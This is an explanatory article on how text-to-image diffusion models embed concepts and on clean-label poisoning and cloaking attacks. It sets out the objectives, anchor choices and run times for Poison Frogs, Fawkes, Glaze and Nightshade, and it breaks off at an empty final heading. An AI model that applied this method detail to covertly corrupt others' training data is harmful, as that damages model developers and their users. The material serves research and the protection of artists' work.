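# Feature extractors and concept-embedding maps for attacking and auditing text-to-image diffusion models

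## How text-to-image models represent words and images

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It represents words and pictures as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector for a word, prompt or image is its *embedding*, and a *feature extractor* is a trained network, or part of one, that produces embeddings. A *concept* here is anything a prompt can name, such as an object ("dog") or an art style ("cubism"). Training tends to place inputs with similar content near each other, so the distances between embeddings roughly show which concepts a model groups together. A *concept-embedding map* consists of the positions of many concepts in one embedding space and the distances between them.

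Researchers use concept-embedding maps to attack and audit text-to-image models. An attacker can alter images so slightly that people barely notice, yet a model trained on them learns something false. Glaze and Nightshade are tools of this kind, made for artists who object to AI companies training on their work. An auditor can look for concepts that a model confuses or links. Both uses depend on which feature extractor produced the map, and a single text-to-image system involves several.

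### From prompt to picture

The standard design is the latent diffusion model, introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and widely known as Stable Diffusion. Given a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", the *text encoder* splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one embedding per token. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model that relates pictures to captions. The encoder's weights stay frozen while the rest of the generator trains (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

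The picture starts as a small grid of random noise, called the *latent*. For a 512 × 512 picture, the grid has 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the grid, and the sampler removes part of it. This cycle repeats for tens or hundreds of steps.

At every step the prompt steers the denoiser through *cross-attention*:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

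Q = W_Q · φ(z_t),  K = W_K · τ(y),  V = W_V · τ(y)

Here y is the prompt, τ(y) its token embeddings, z_t the noisy latent at step t, φ(z_t) the denoiser's intermediate features, and d the length of the query and key vectors. The three W matrices are learned. The model computes a query for each grid position, and a key and a value for each token. The product of a query and a key scores how much the token matters at that position. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. The weights for a single token can be plotted as a heat map over the picture. *CoCoNO* (2024) shows maps for "cow" and "buffalo" that are bright where each animal stands, though they are only 16 × 16 cells after averaging over all layers.

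When the last step is done, a decoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

### From training image to latent

The *image encoder* compresses a training image into the same kind of grid that generation starts from. This reduces 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 latent values, a factor of 48, according to the datahacker.rs tutorial *LLM_log #014*. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce the original picture, with penalties for visible differences and unrealistic local texture. They did not use captions, so the image encoder's space mostly represents how a picture looks, and two photographs of dogs in different poses can be far apart in it.

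Words and pictures meet in the next stage. The training program adds random noise ε to the latent, and the denoiser has to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption's embeddings. Training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. With both encoders frozen, as in Stable Diffusion, the link between the word "dog" and pictures of dogs has to form in the denoiser's weights. A doctored image can damage that link only by entering the training data, because the image encoder plays no part when a user generates a picture from text alone.

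"The embedding of a dog" might mean the text encoder's vectors, the image encoder's grid or the denoiser's intermediate features. These are different spaces, so distances in one cannot be compared with distances in another.

CLIP can also cause confusion because it is used in two roles. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) describes how training aligns its text and image encoders in a single space. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Researchers use both encoders as a separate classifier to check generated images. They embed the image and a list of candidate labels, then pick the label that fits best. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) scored their attacks this way in *Nightshade*. On images from models that had not been attacked, the classifier's label matched the prompt more than 92% of the time, so a few per cent of apparent attack success would appear with no attack at all. They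 also asked people to rate the images, which is a sensible check when the classifier and the generator may share a text encoder.

### Which encoders current models use

The text encoders in these models have changed a great deal since 2022, as the table shows. The Stable Diffusion rows are based on *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP, and the ViT labels denote network sizes.

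| Generator | Text encoder (numbers per token) | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L (768) | Stable Diffusion's own |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H (1,024) | Stable Diffusion's own, with a retuned decoder |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG joined (2,048) | Same design, trained afresh |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral 3 vision-language model | FLUX.2's own |
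| Lens (2026) | GPT-OSS language model | FLUX.2's |
| MOSS-Image (2026) | Qwen3.5-9B language model (4,096) | FLUX.2's |

Models released between SDXL and FLUX.2 include Stable Diffusion 3, which pairs CLIP with T5, a text encoder from language research. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) gives CLIP's 77-token limit as one reason for using other text encoders. According to its maker, Black Forest Labs (2025), FLUX.2 couples a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to the image generator. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists a separate FLUX.2 autoencoder. *Lens* (2026) and the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describe generators that combine a general language model with the same autoencoder.

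*Redirecting the Flow* (2026) traces the denoiser's move from the U-Net, a convolutional network, to transformers. In Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, text and image tokens pass through the transformer together, so the prompt's embeddings change from layer to layer. Cross-attention maps made for the U-Net need to be adapted for these models.

An older map built with CLIP's text encoder describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 well but FLUX.2 hardly at all. Image changes may transfer between models more easily. A change aimed at FLUX.2's image encoder would also shift the latents in Lens and MOSS-Image, but whether models trained on those latents would fail in the same way would need to be tested.

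There are other leading open models besides these three. According to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*, Ideogram 4.0 led the open-weight models on the DesignArena leaderboard. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, Qwen Image 2.1 led the open-weight models at image editing on another leaderboard. Either model may use different encoders from these three.

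Some strong generators do not use diffusion to compose the picture. In November 2026 Nvidia released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026) that the model is autoregressive. It produces visual tokens in sequence, as a language model produces words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. By Nvidia's figures, the full system around the model beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on several benchmarks and lost on two. This doesn't show how GPT Image 2 works, but it is a reason not to apply findings about latent diffusion to a commercial service whose design is unknown.

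### Measuring and plotting distance

This literature often uses two measures of closeness, which can disagree. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, with invented values of (1, 2, 2) for "dog", (2, 4, 4) for "puppy" and (2, 2, 1) for "wolf".

The *L2 distance* between two vectors is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. From "dog" to "puppy" it is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and from "dog" to "wolf" it is √(1 + 0 + 1) ≈ 1.41. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For "dog" and "puppy" it is 18 / (3 × 6) = 1, and for "dog" and "wolf" it is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. So the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "wolf" by L2 distance but "puppy" by cosine similarity.

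L2 distance and cosine similarity rank pairs of vectors the same way if every vector is first scaled to length one, because the squared L2 distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Without that scaling, a claim that two concepts are "close" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. An L2 cut-off chosen for one encoder also has no meaning for another. A text encoder outputs a vector for every token, so researchers must decide how to reduce a prompt to one vector, for instance by averaging.

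Plots also distort the embeddings, because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects every point onto the two directions along which the embeddings vary most. Projection can shorten the distance between points but never lengthen it, so points far apart in a PCA plot are also far apart in the original space, while points that overlap may differ greatly in a direction the plot omits.

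t-SNE works from neighbourhoods instead. It arranges the points so that those close together in the full space tend to stay close on the page, and it sacrifices most other things to do so. The gap between two clusters is not a measurement, and neither is a cluster's size. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, warn that t-SNE and the similar method UMAP can each produce a different picture from the same data, and that the picture can depend heavily on the settings. In their own map they traced a smooth path from water to beach to rocky cliffs, then cautioned that they did not know how that path ran in the original space. Any claim about distance should therefore rest on the full embeddings.

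### Poisoning, perturbations and access

*Poisoning* means adding training examples designed to make the trained model behave wrongly. A crude attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, which a person or an automated filter can catch. A *clean-label* attack is harder to catch because it keeps the caption accurate and alters the picture with a *perturbation*, a small, deliberate change to the pixels that shifts the image's features.

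The *perceptual budget* limits how visible the perturbation may be. The same pixel change is easier to see on a clear sky than on fur, so many studies use LPIPS, a learned score of visual difference, instead of just capping the change to each pixel. LPIPS passes both versions of an image through a trained vision network, which is another feature extractor, and compares the activations at several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements. Identical images score zero, and a low score makes it likely, but not certain, that a person will miss the change.

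An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the model's embedding of an image and adjust the pixels accordingly. Most commercial services provide only outputs, so an attacker can send prompts and look at the pictures but cannot read an embedding. The usual workaround is to design the perturbation on an open model and hope that it transfers. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes one such attack as reliable when the attacker knows the victim's network, and treats differences between feature extractors as the obstacle otherwise. Auditors without the weights must also rely on the pictures, which they can have judged by people or by a model such as CLIP.

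### Origins in image classifiers

These methods are older than text-to-image diffusion. They come from work on classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to mislabel one chosen picture, the target t. They took a picture b from another class and searched for a poison image p:

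p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the vector in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term pulls the poison's features onto the target's, a "feature collision". The second keeps the pixels close to b, with β setting how strictly. If t is a fish and b a dog, the poison looks like a dog and honestly earns the label "dog", but its features are those of the fish. Training moves the boundary between the classes to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish next to it goes along.

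The team tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. With one poison image among 1,801 training images, the attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The setting was very favourable to the attack because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it was bound to fit every image, including the poison.

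A single poison failed when every layer of a different network was retrained, because the early layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class. Reaching success rates of up to 60% required about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. In latent diffusion, by contrast, the image encoder usually stays frozen, so retraining cannot undo a shift in that encoder's space, although the denoiser may still learn to compensate. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposed checking whether a training image's label agrees with those of its neighbours in feature space.

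*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a privacy tool. A user "cloaks" her photographs before posting them, so that a face-recognition system trained on them learns the wrong features for her and fails to recognise her in ordinary photographs. Poison Frogs aimed to cause an error on one picture, while Fawkes aimed to cause errors on every future picture of a person. The tool alters each photograph, within a perceptual budget, so that its features move towards those of a photograph of a dissimilar person. This is faster than searching for the change that moves the features as far as possible from the original, and it avoids extreme values that would make the cloak easy to detect.

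In the developers' tests, cloaking prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and every time against the 2020 versions of services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. But users rarely control every photograph of themselves, and when half the training photographs were uncloaked, protection stayed above 80% only with an extra decoy identity.

Fawkes measured distances without a picture of the space, but Carter and colleagues drew one for their Activation Atlas. They ran a million photographs through a classifier called InceptionV1, took one activation vector from each and laid the vectors out in two dimensions. For each region of this map, they generated an image showing what the network responded to there. In a map of only the class "great white shark", they noticed a feature that also responded to baseballs, apparently because red stitching resembles teeth and gums. When they pasted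 a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, with patches of random noise as a control. The patches switched the label to the intended class in about two photographs out of five, and in about half when the team chose the best corner and size. Adding noodles to get a frying pan labelled as a wok worked less well than adding the baseball. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they stressed that many comparisons between classes yield no usable patch and that patches built by direct optimisation work far more reliably.

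## Measuring which concepts lie close together

Researchers can build a concept-embedding map from a trained model without retraining it or generating images. They list the concepts, run each one through the text encoder, compute the distance between every pair of vectors, and choose a threshold below which two concepts count as related. Choosing the threshold is the hard part, because the distances alone don't determine how close two concepts must be to count as related.

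### The LAION-Aesthetic survey

Shan and colleagues built such a map for *Nightshade* to find out how many pictures of each concept a model is trained on. Poisoned pictures compete with clean pictures of the same concept, so the team expected concepts with few pictures to be the easiest to corrupt. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, then the most frequently used open dataset for training text-to-image models. It holds 600 million images, whose captions contain 22,833 different valid English words. The team checked the words against WordNet, a lexical database, and treated every noun as a concept.

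A concept's *word frequency* is the share of captions that contain it:

word frequency(c) = (captions containing c) ÷ (all captions)

More than 92% of the concepts had a word frequency below 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000 images each. The team also sampled ten of the most common words in prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Six of these words also had a frequency at or below 0.04%, and the average across all ten was 0.07%.

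Word frequency understates what a model has to learn from, since a caption about a "puppy" also teaches it something about dogs. *Semantic frequency* therefore includes the captions of a concept's neighbours:

semantic frequency(c) = (captions containing c, or any c′ with ‖τ(c) − τ(c′)‖ < 4.8) ÷ (all captions)

Here τ is CLIP's text encoder and the double bars stand for L2 distance. The team based the value 4.8 on measured distances between synonyms.

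| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 7.7 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 2.1 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 31 |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 1.3 |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 39 |

For "night", the count rises from 1.32 million images to about 10.1 million. "Anime" barely gains, so it must have few neighbours or only rare ones. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, since "neon" has about 26 times the semantic frequency of "anime" but occurs slightly less often. The distribution still has a long tail under the new measure, with more than 92% of concepts linked to less than 0.2% of the images, or 1.2 million.

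These shares of the dataset are small, but the counts aren't, and *Nightshade* is imprecise about this. Its abstract puts the number of training samples for a concept "on the order of thousands". That fits a small model the team trained from scratch on a million images, where the 121 concepts they attacked averaged 2,260 related images each. For the large pretrained models, the average was 986,000. Even "alien", the rarest of the ten Midjourney words, occurs in about 52,000 LAION-Aesthetic captions.

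Some evidence suggests that semantic frequency measures something real. When mislabelled pictures were used to attack 15 objects in the small model, success correlated strongly with semantic frequency but only weakly with word frequency. Attacks also do less damage to untargeted concepts that are farther from the target. But the sample is small, and the comparison used only a threshold of 4.8, so 4 or 6 might have worked just as well.

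The team also plotted the common nouns with PCA and shaded each by its semantic frequency, which peaked at 4.17%. "Seashell" is far from most other words in the plot, and since a PCA plot never exaggerates distances, it is also far from them in the original space.

### Which vectors to measure

A text encoder looks up a vector for each token in a fixed token table, then transforms these vectors layer by layer into the output that the generator uses. The LAION-Aesthetic survey ran each concept through the encoder, but other studies measure distances in the token table, where the results can be very different.

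Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "apple" in CLIP's token table. By cosine similarity, the nearest tokens were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By L2 distance, they were an invisible formatting character and four odd strings, including "heartnews" and "samanthaprabhu". In the token table, then, a vector's direction carries most of the meaning, and L2 distance tends to pick out unrelated tokens whose vectors have similar length.

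This does not overturn the 4.8 threshold, because the encoder's final step normalises the scale of each vector, so the two measures should largely agree on its output. It does show that a measure suited to the encoder's output may fail on its input. *Nightshade* uses L2 distance to define a concept's neighbours and cosine similarity to rank captions by their closeness to a concept.

Users can also add to the token table. In *textual inversion*, a user invents a token for a new subject, such as their own dog, and adjusts only that token's vector until the generator reproduces a few photographs of the dog. Kim and colleagues found that these learned vectors often have a length above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. With a vector that long, a prompt for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

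They trace the problem to the encoder's layers. Each layer normalises its input before computing an update, so if a token's vector is very long, the small vector added to record its position in the prompt almost vanishes. The update is also limited in size, so adding it hardly changes the long vector's direction. Each layer turned the learned vectors by 21° on average, compared with 34° for vectors that Kim and colleagues held to a normal length. The long vector therefore picks up little information from the rest of the prompt.

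### Close to one word but drawing another

Ordinary textual inversion can place a vector far from every real word. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tried the opposite and forced each learned vector v to stay close to a chosen starting word w:

‖v − e(w)‖ ≤ δ · min ‖e(w′) − e(w)‖, taken over all other words w′

Here e(w) is the word's entry in the token table, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest other word. With δ = 0.5, the vector can move at most half that distance, so the starting word remains its nearest neighbour.

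The team trained 4,800 vectors, one for each combination of 40 subjects, ten starting words per subject, four values of δ and three models. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector and an image classifier. The team used eight example pictures per subject and kept the models' weights fixed.

Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5. One vector's nearest word was "cat", yet Stable Diffusion generated a vase from it. Starting from a related word gave no major advantage over starting from an unrelated one. The scoring was fairly lenient, since a CLIP classifier only had to choose among subjects from the same dataset. But an unrelated word's neighbourhood clearly contained vectors for many different subjects.

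A vector next to "cat" can mean "vase", so whether a map can be trusted depends on how its vectors were produced. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between the token tables of each pair of models, using more than 40,000 shared words, and used it to transfer vectors from one model to the other. The vectors for ordinary words still worked in nearly every case, with some loss in object detection. Random points near ordinary words gave a similar result. Optimised vectors, however, lost much of their performance when they were kept close to their starting words.

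This suggests that most points around a word behave much like the word itself, while a few directions lead to very different behaviour. A random step in 1,024 dimensions will almost certainly miss those directions, but an optimiser finds them because it calculates which way to move. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since they usually tolerate random noise but can fail when someone tunes noise of the same size against them.

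Training has shaped the vectors of ordinary words through their use in real captions, so the distance between "dog" and "wolf" can be informative. Most of the space between these vectors has not been shaped this way, and a learned token can lie there. An auditor who receives such a token from an unknown source should therefore not identify it by its nearest word.

The team also found where in the text encoder the subject changes. They took a vector that started at "strawberry" and was trained to produce a sombrero, then generated images with the encoder cut off after different numbers of layers. The early layers produced strawberries, and the sombrero had appeared by layer 24. In t-SNE plots, vectors grouped by starting word in the early layers and by learned subject at the end. A map of the encoder's output would therefore probably place this vector near "sombrero". This is a stronger objection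 to maps of the token table than to the LAION-Aesthetic survey.

### Drawing pictures from inside the encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, had already cut text encoders short to see how they process ordinary prompts. Their method takes the vectors from an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation and lets the generator draw from the result:

image at layer l = Diff(LN(hˡ))

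where hˡ stands for the vectors of all tokens after layer l, LN for the final normalisation and Diff for the whole diffusion process. This requires no extra training. The team applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP-type encoder, and to DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They drew pictures from every fourth layer with four random seeds. Ten people and the model GPT-4V then answered about 66,560 questions, such as whether a given animal appeared in the picture.

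In DeepFloyd, a single object usually emerged between layers 4 and 16, an object in a stated colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects, each with its own colour, between layers 20 and 24. Early layers often produced the right concepts without the relations between them, which Toker and colleagues call a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 turned the clouds into frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud.

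Rare concepts also needed more layers to become recognisable. The team classed animals as common or uncommon by the daily views of their Wikipedia pages, and confirmed that the common ones appear more often in a large set of image captions. Common animals such as the kangaroo were recognisable as early as layer 8, while uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly needed the top layers. Pictures from successive T5 layers showed first an unspecified animal, then a mammal, then the right species, whereas CLIP's first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal. A map drawn from T5's middle layers would probably place many rare species too close together, and most of the concepts in the LAION-Aesthetic survey are rare.

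The method can also help diagnose mistakes. Given "a black bird and a green bear", the model drew a black bear at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Given "a green cat and a blue rocket", it drew each correctly at some intermediate layer but failed to combine them in the final picture. The final pictures had similar faults, but the intermediate layers suggest different causes.

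These pictures are hard to interpret because the generator learned to use only the encoder's final output. A bad picture from layer 8 might mean that the information is missing, or that the layer stores it in a form the generator can't use. The main results also cover only prompts that the full model drew correctly. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts the approach to image encoders and tracks the contributions of individual components.

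### What a map of words leaves out

Small changes in the threshold can substantially change which concepts count as neighbours. In a later experiment, Shan and colleagues sorted 2,000 concepts by distance from a poisoned one. On average, 5 lay within 3.0 of it, 18 within 6.0 and 70 within 9.0. If these distances are on the same scale as the survey's, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 would more than triple the number of neighbours, and raising it to 9 would multiply the number by 14. Semantic frequency could change even more, because one very common word just inside the threshold can outweigh dozens of rare ones.

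Thresholds don't carry over between spaces. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from six generators that take one of 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of a prompt. The vectors that specify what to draw had average cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. Most cut-offs would count a teapot and a shark as the same concept, even though the models draw both correctly.

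The classes differ in a few of the vector's 1,152 numbers. In one model, setting the 8 largest numbers to zero ruined the pictures, while doing the same to the 448 smallest had little effect. Each vector is the sum of a class embedding and a step embedding that all classes share, which may explain part of the similarity. These models have no text encoder, so the figures are not direct evidence about the 4.8 threshold.

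Another weakness is that a single word has no context. The concepts that Shan and colleagues attacked include "mouse", which could mean an animal or a computer accessory, and "orange", which could mean a fruit or a colour. A word's vector changes when the word appears in a full prompt. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out that the vector for "Church" in "An image of Church" picks up weak traces of the words before it.

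*TIE* (2026) explains that this influence runs only one way in CLIP, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The vector for "mouse" is therefore the same in "mouse pad" and "mouse trap", and any difference must appear in later tokens. Some generators also use the padding tokens that extend short prompts to a fixed length. *Padding Tone* (2025) analysed six models and found that padding can carry meaning when the text encoder was trained or fine-tuned along with the generator. A map with one vector per noun omits both the differences in later tokens and any meaning carried by padding.

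Researchers also disagree about how far to trust distances between CLIP's text embeddings. CLIP's training compares images with captions but never captions with each other. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues argue in *Cross the Gap* (2025) that two captions can therefore be equally close to a picture without being close to each other. They tested this by taking one caption of a photograph and searching for the others. With the size of CLIP used in Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing caption embeddings directly averaged 38.2 out of 100. The average rose to 41.3 when they first converted the query caption into an image-side vector, by adjusting an artificial input to the image encoder until its output resembled the caption's embedding. Gains across models and datasets ranged from about 1 to 5 points.

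*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) rejects the reasoning behind that hypothesis. An image's similarity to one caption doesn't determine its position in a d-dimensional embedding space, but its similarities to d linearly independent captions do. The same is true of a caption's similarities to images. The argument assumes fixed reference points, which, as Herzog and Wang acknowledge, don't exist in real training.

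Herzog and Wang compared CLIP with DINO, a family of models trained on images alone. On the simple task of using a picture of a cat or dog to retrieve others of the same animal, CLIP scored 87.1 and DINOv2 scored 81.8, so the weak results can't be unique to models trained on captions. Herzog and Wang instead blame ambiguous tasks, since a cat picture and a dog picture may be alike in many other ways. That could explain the caption results too, because two people describing the same photograph may mention different things. But Herzog and Wang measured only distances between images, and they say their experiments do not strictly disprove the hypothesis. Even if Mistretta and colleagues are right, gains of a few points suggest that text distances are only somewhat inaccurate.

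Even accurate distances between text embeddings would describe only text, not images. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) plotted embeddings of simple scenes, such as a red cube beside a blue sphere, using a method that tries to preserve the distances between them. The embeddings formed a partial grid of colours and shapes, which was clearest for text and more distorted for CLIP's image embeddings. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) treats text and image embeddings as having different geometries, so that a sum of text concepts cannot fully reproduce an image's embedding. Both papers study models that match images with text, not the image encoder of a latent diffusion model.

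Distances between text embeddings can make concepts look more or less closely related than they are. An auditing system called MultiMon found sentences with different meanings to which CLIP's text encoder gives nearly identical embeddings. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon", although the two lie far apart in the text embedding space. The two often appear together in pictures, and the generator can learn that association.

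## Designing image perturbations from feature distances

A poisoned image reaches the model through an image feature extractor, so an attacker cannot use a map of words to decide which pixels to change. Instead, the attacker measures the distance between two images in the extractor's feature space, then reduces it without visibly altering either image.

### From a distance to a change in pixels

Shan and colleagues compute each Nightshade picture by solving

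min over δ:  ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is an ordinary picture of the *poisoned concept*, such as a dog, and δ is the perturbation added to its pixel values. F is the image feature extractor of a generator the attacker can download, which in a latent diffusion model is the image encoder. The *anchor image* a shows the *destination concept*, such as a cat, which the poisoned model should learn to draw instead. The first term is the squared L2 distance between the features of the altered dog picture and those of the cat picture. In the second term, LPIPS(δ) is the visual difference between x and x + δ, p is the perceptual budget, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it.

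The second term is zero while the change stays within the budget p, whereas Poison Frogs penalised every change, however small. But the limit is soft, so if α is too small, the optimiser will exceed p whenever that brings the features close enough to the anchor's.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how a faint change can move features a long way. Suppose the extractor is linear and outputs a single number, F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A 512 × 512 colour picture has 786,432 values. Let every weight be +0.001 or −0.001, and let the attacker move every value by 0.01, which is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If each move has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up:

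786,432 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 7.9

If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical movement is

√786,432 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009

Both perturbations change every value by the same amount, but the first moves the feature almost 900 times as far. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to what the picture shows, F(x) for an unaltered picture will usually lie between −1 and 1. A shift of 7.9 therefore moves F(x) far outside that range.

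Real extractors are harder for an attacker to work with because a latent contains thousands of numbers, and one set of pixel changes has to move many of them at once. The extractor is also nonlinear, so whether raising or lowering a pixel value helps depends on the current values of the others. The attacker's program therefore computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel value, and changes the pixels slightly in that direction. It then repeats both steps, usually hundreds of times.

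### Glaze: moving only the style

The objective works with any anchor image, so choosing one is much of the design. *Glaze* (2023) describes an earlier tool from the same University of Chicago group. It protects artists from a mimic who copies their style by fine-tuning a generator, that is, continuing its training on a few dozen of their pictures.

The group first tried Fawkes, its cloaking tool for faces, but it protected artworks poorly even when the changes were highly visible. Their explanation is that a face recogniser's features mostly represent identity, while a generator's features must retain enough to rebuild the picture, including objects, positions and colours. Shifting all of these features uses up the perceptual budget on ones that have little to do with style, such as the position of a tree.

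Isolating style features directly would be difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Impressionism probably shows up more in colour features and cubism more in shape. Glaze avoids the problem in three steps.

1. **Choose a target style.** The program averages the features of the artist's own pictures and does the same for each candidate style. It ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. With the 1,119 candidates in the developers' tests, about 280 would qualify.
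2. **Make a style-transferred copy.** Stable Diffusion redraws the artwork in the target style, for example as an oil painting by Van Gogh, while roughly keeping its subject and layout.
3. **Compute the perturbation.** The optimiser solves the same problem as Nightshade, with the redrawn copy as the anchor image.

The original and its copy show the same scene, so the distance between them comes mostly from style, and the optimiser uses most of its perturbation budget to change style. But if the redrawing also moves a figure or changes the background, the optimiser uses part of the budget to imitate those changes.

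The first step uses a target style at a moderate distance from the artist's own. A style that is too close gives little protection, since an untrained viewer may not see much difference between, for example, Impressionism and Fauvism. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) attributes the upper limit to the visual noise that a very different target would create. The paper also describes Glaze as maximising the distance to the redrawn copy, but Glaze's formula minimises it. An artist gets the most protection by using the same target for every picture, because the mimic's model then learns one consistent wrong style.

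The perturbation can work even if it moves the features only part of the way to the target. The developers argue that a generator interpolates between the styles it has learned, so a partial shift produces a blend, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes. Such a blend is of little use to a mimic. The optimisation runs for 500 steps, which takes an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

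The program that artists download has changed since then, so tests of the 2023 algorithm may not describe the current release exactly. According to the tool's website, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 is now available.

### Nightshade: three steps to a poisoned picture

Glaze works on the assumption that most of the mimic's training pictures are cloaked. Nightshade has to work when the poisoned pictures are a tiny share of a general dataset, so each one needs as much influence as possible.

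The attacker starts with a collection of captioned pictures of the poisoned concept and uses the generator's text encoder to find the 5,000 captions with the highest cosine similarity to the concept's name. If the concept is "dog", this favours captions that are mainly about dogs over captions that mention a dog in passing. The attacker then draws the required number of captions at random, so that a defender cannot repeat the selection. It isn't clear how selective the ranking was in practice, because Shan and colleagues describe a pool of 5,000 pairs in their experiments, the same number that the ranking is supposed to keep.

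Next, the attacker generates one anchor image per caption, using the prompt "a photo of" followed by the destination concept, or "a painting in style of" if the concept is an art style.

In the last step, the program pairs each caption's original picture with an anchor and runs the optimisation. Shan and colleagues used an LPIPS budget of 0.07 and 500 steps, which took 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX. At that rate, 100 pictures would take a little over two and a half hours.

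The perturbed image still looks like a dog, but its latent has moved towards that of a cat, and the denoiser learns to associate this latent with the word "dog". Martin and colleagues found that the perturbations from both Glaze and Nightshade follow the structure of the picture, with their energy concentrated along the same frequency directions as the image content. This makes the perturbations hard to see, but detection programs can look for this regularity.

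Nightshade chooses its destination concept less carefully than Glaze chooses its target style. The destination should be unrelated to the poisoned concept, and in the experiments the team drew it at random from the same category, so objects became other objects and styles became other styles. For example, "hat" became "banana" and "handbag" became "fork". Random selection guards against results that depend on a few easy pairs, but it doesn't show whether a near or a distant destination works better.

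A concept-embedding map made with the text encoder would be of limited help in this choice, because how hard it is to move a picture depends on distances in the image encoder's space. In that space, a brown dog on grass may be closer to a brown cow on grass than to a white dog on a sofa.

Nightshade also relies on the poisoned concept appearing in the caption. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a newer attack that instead poisons the vision-language model a developer uses to caption pictures automatically. The faulty captions then enter the generator's training data.

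### Why consistent anchors make each picture count

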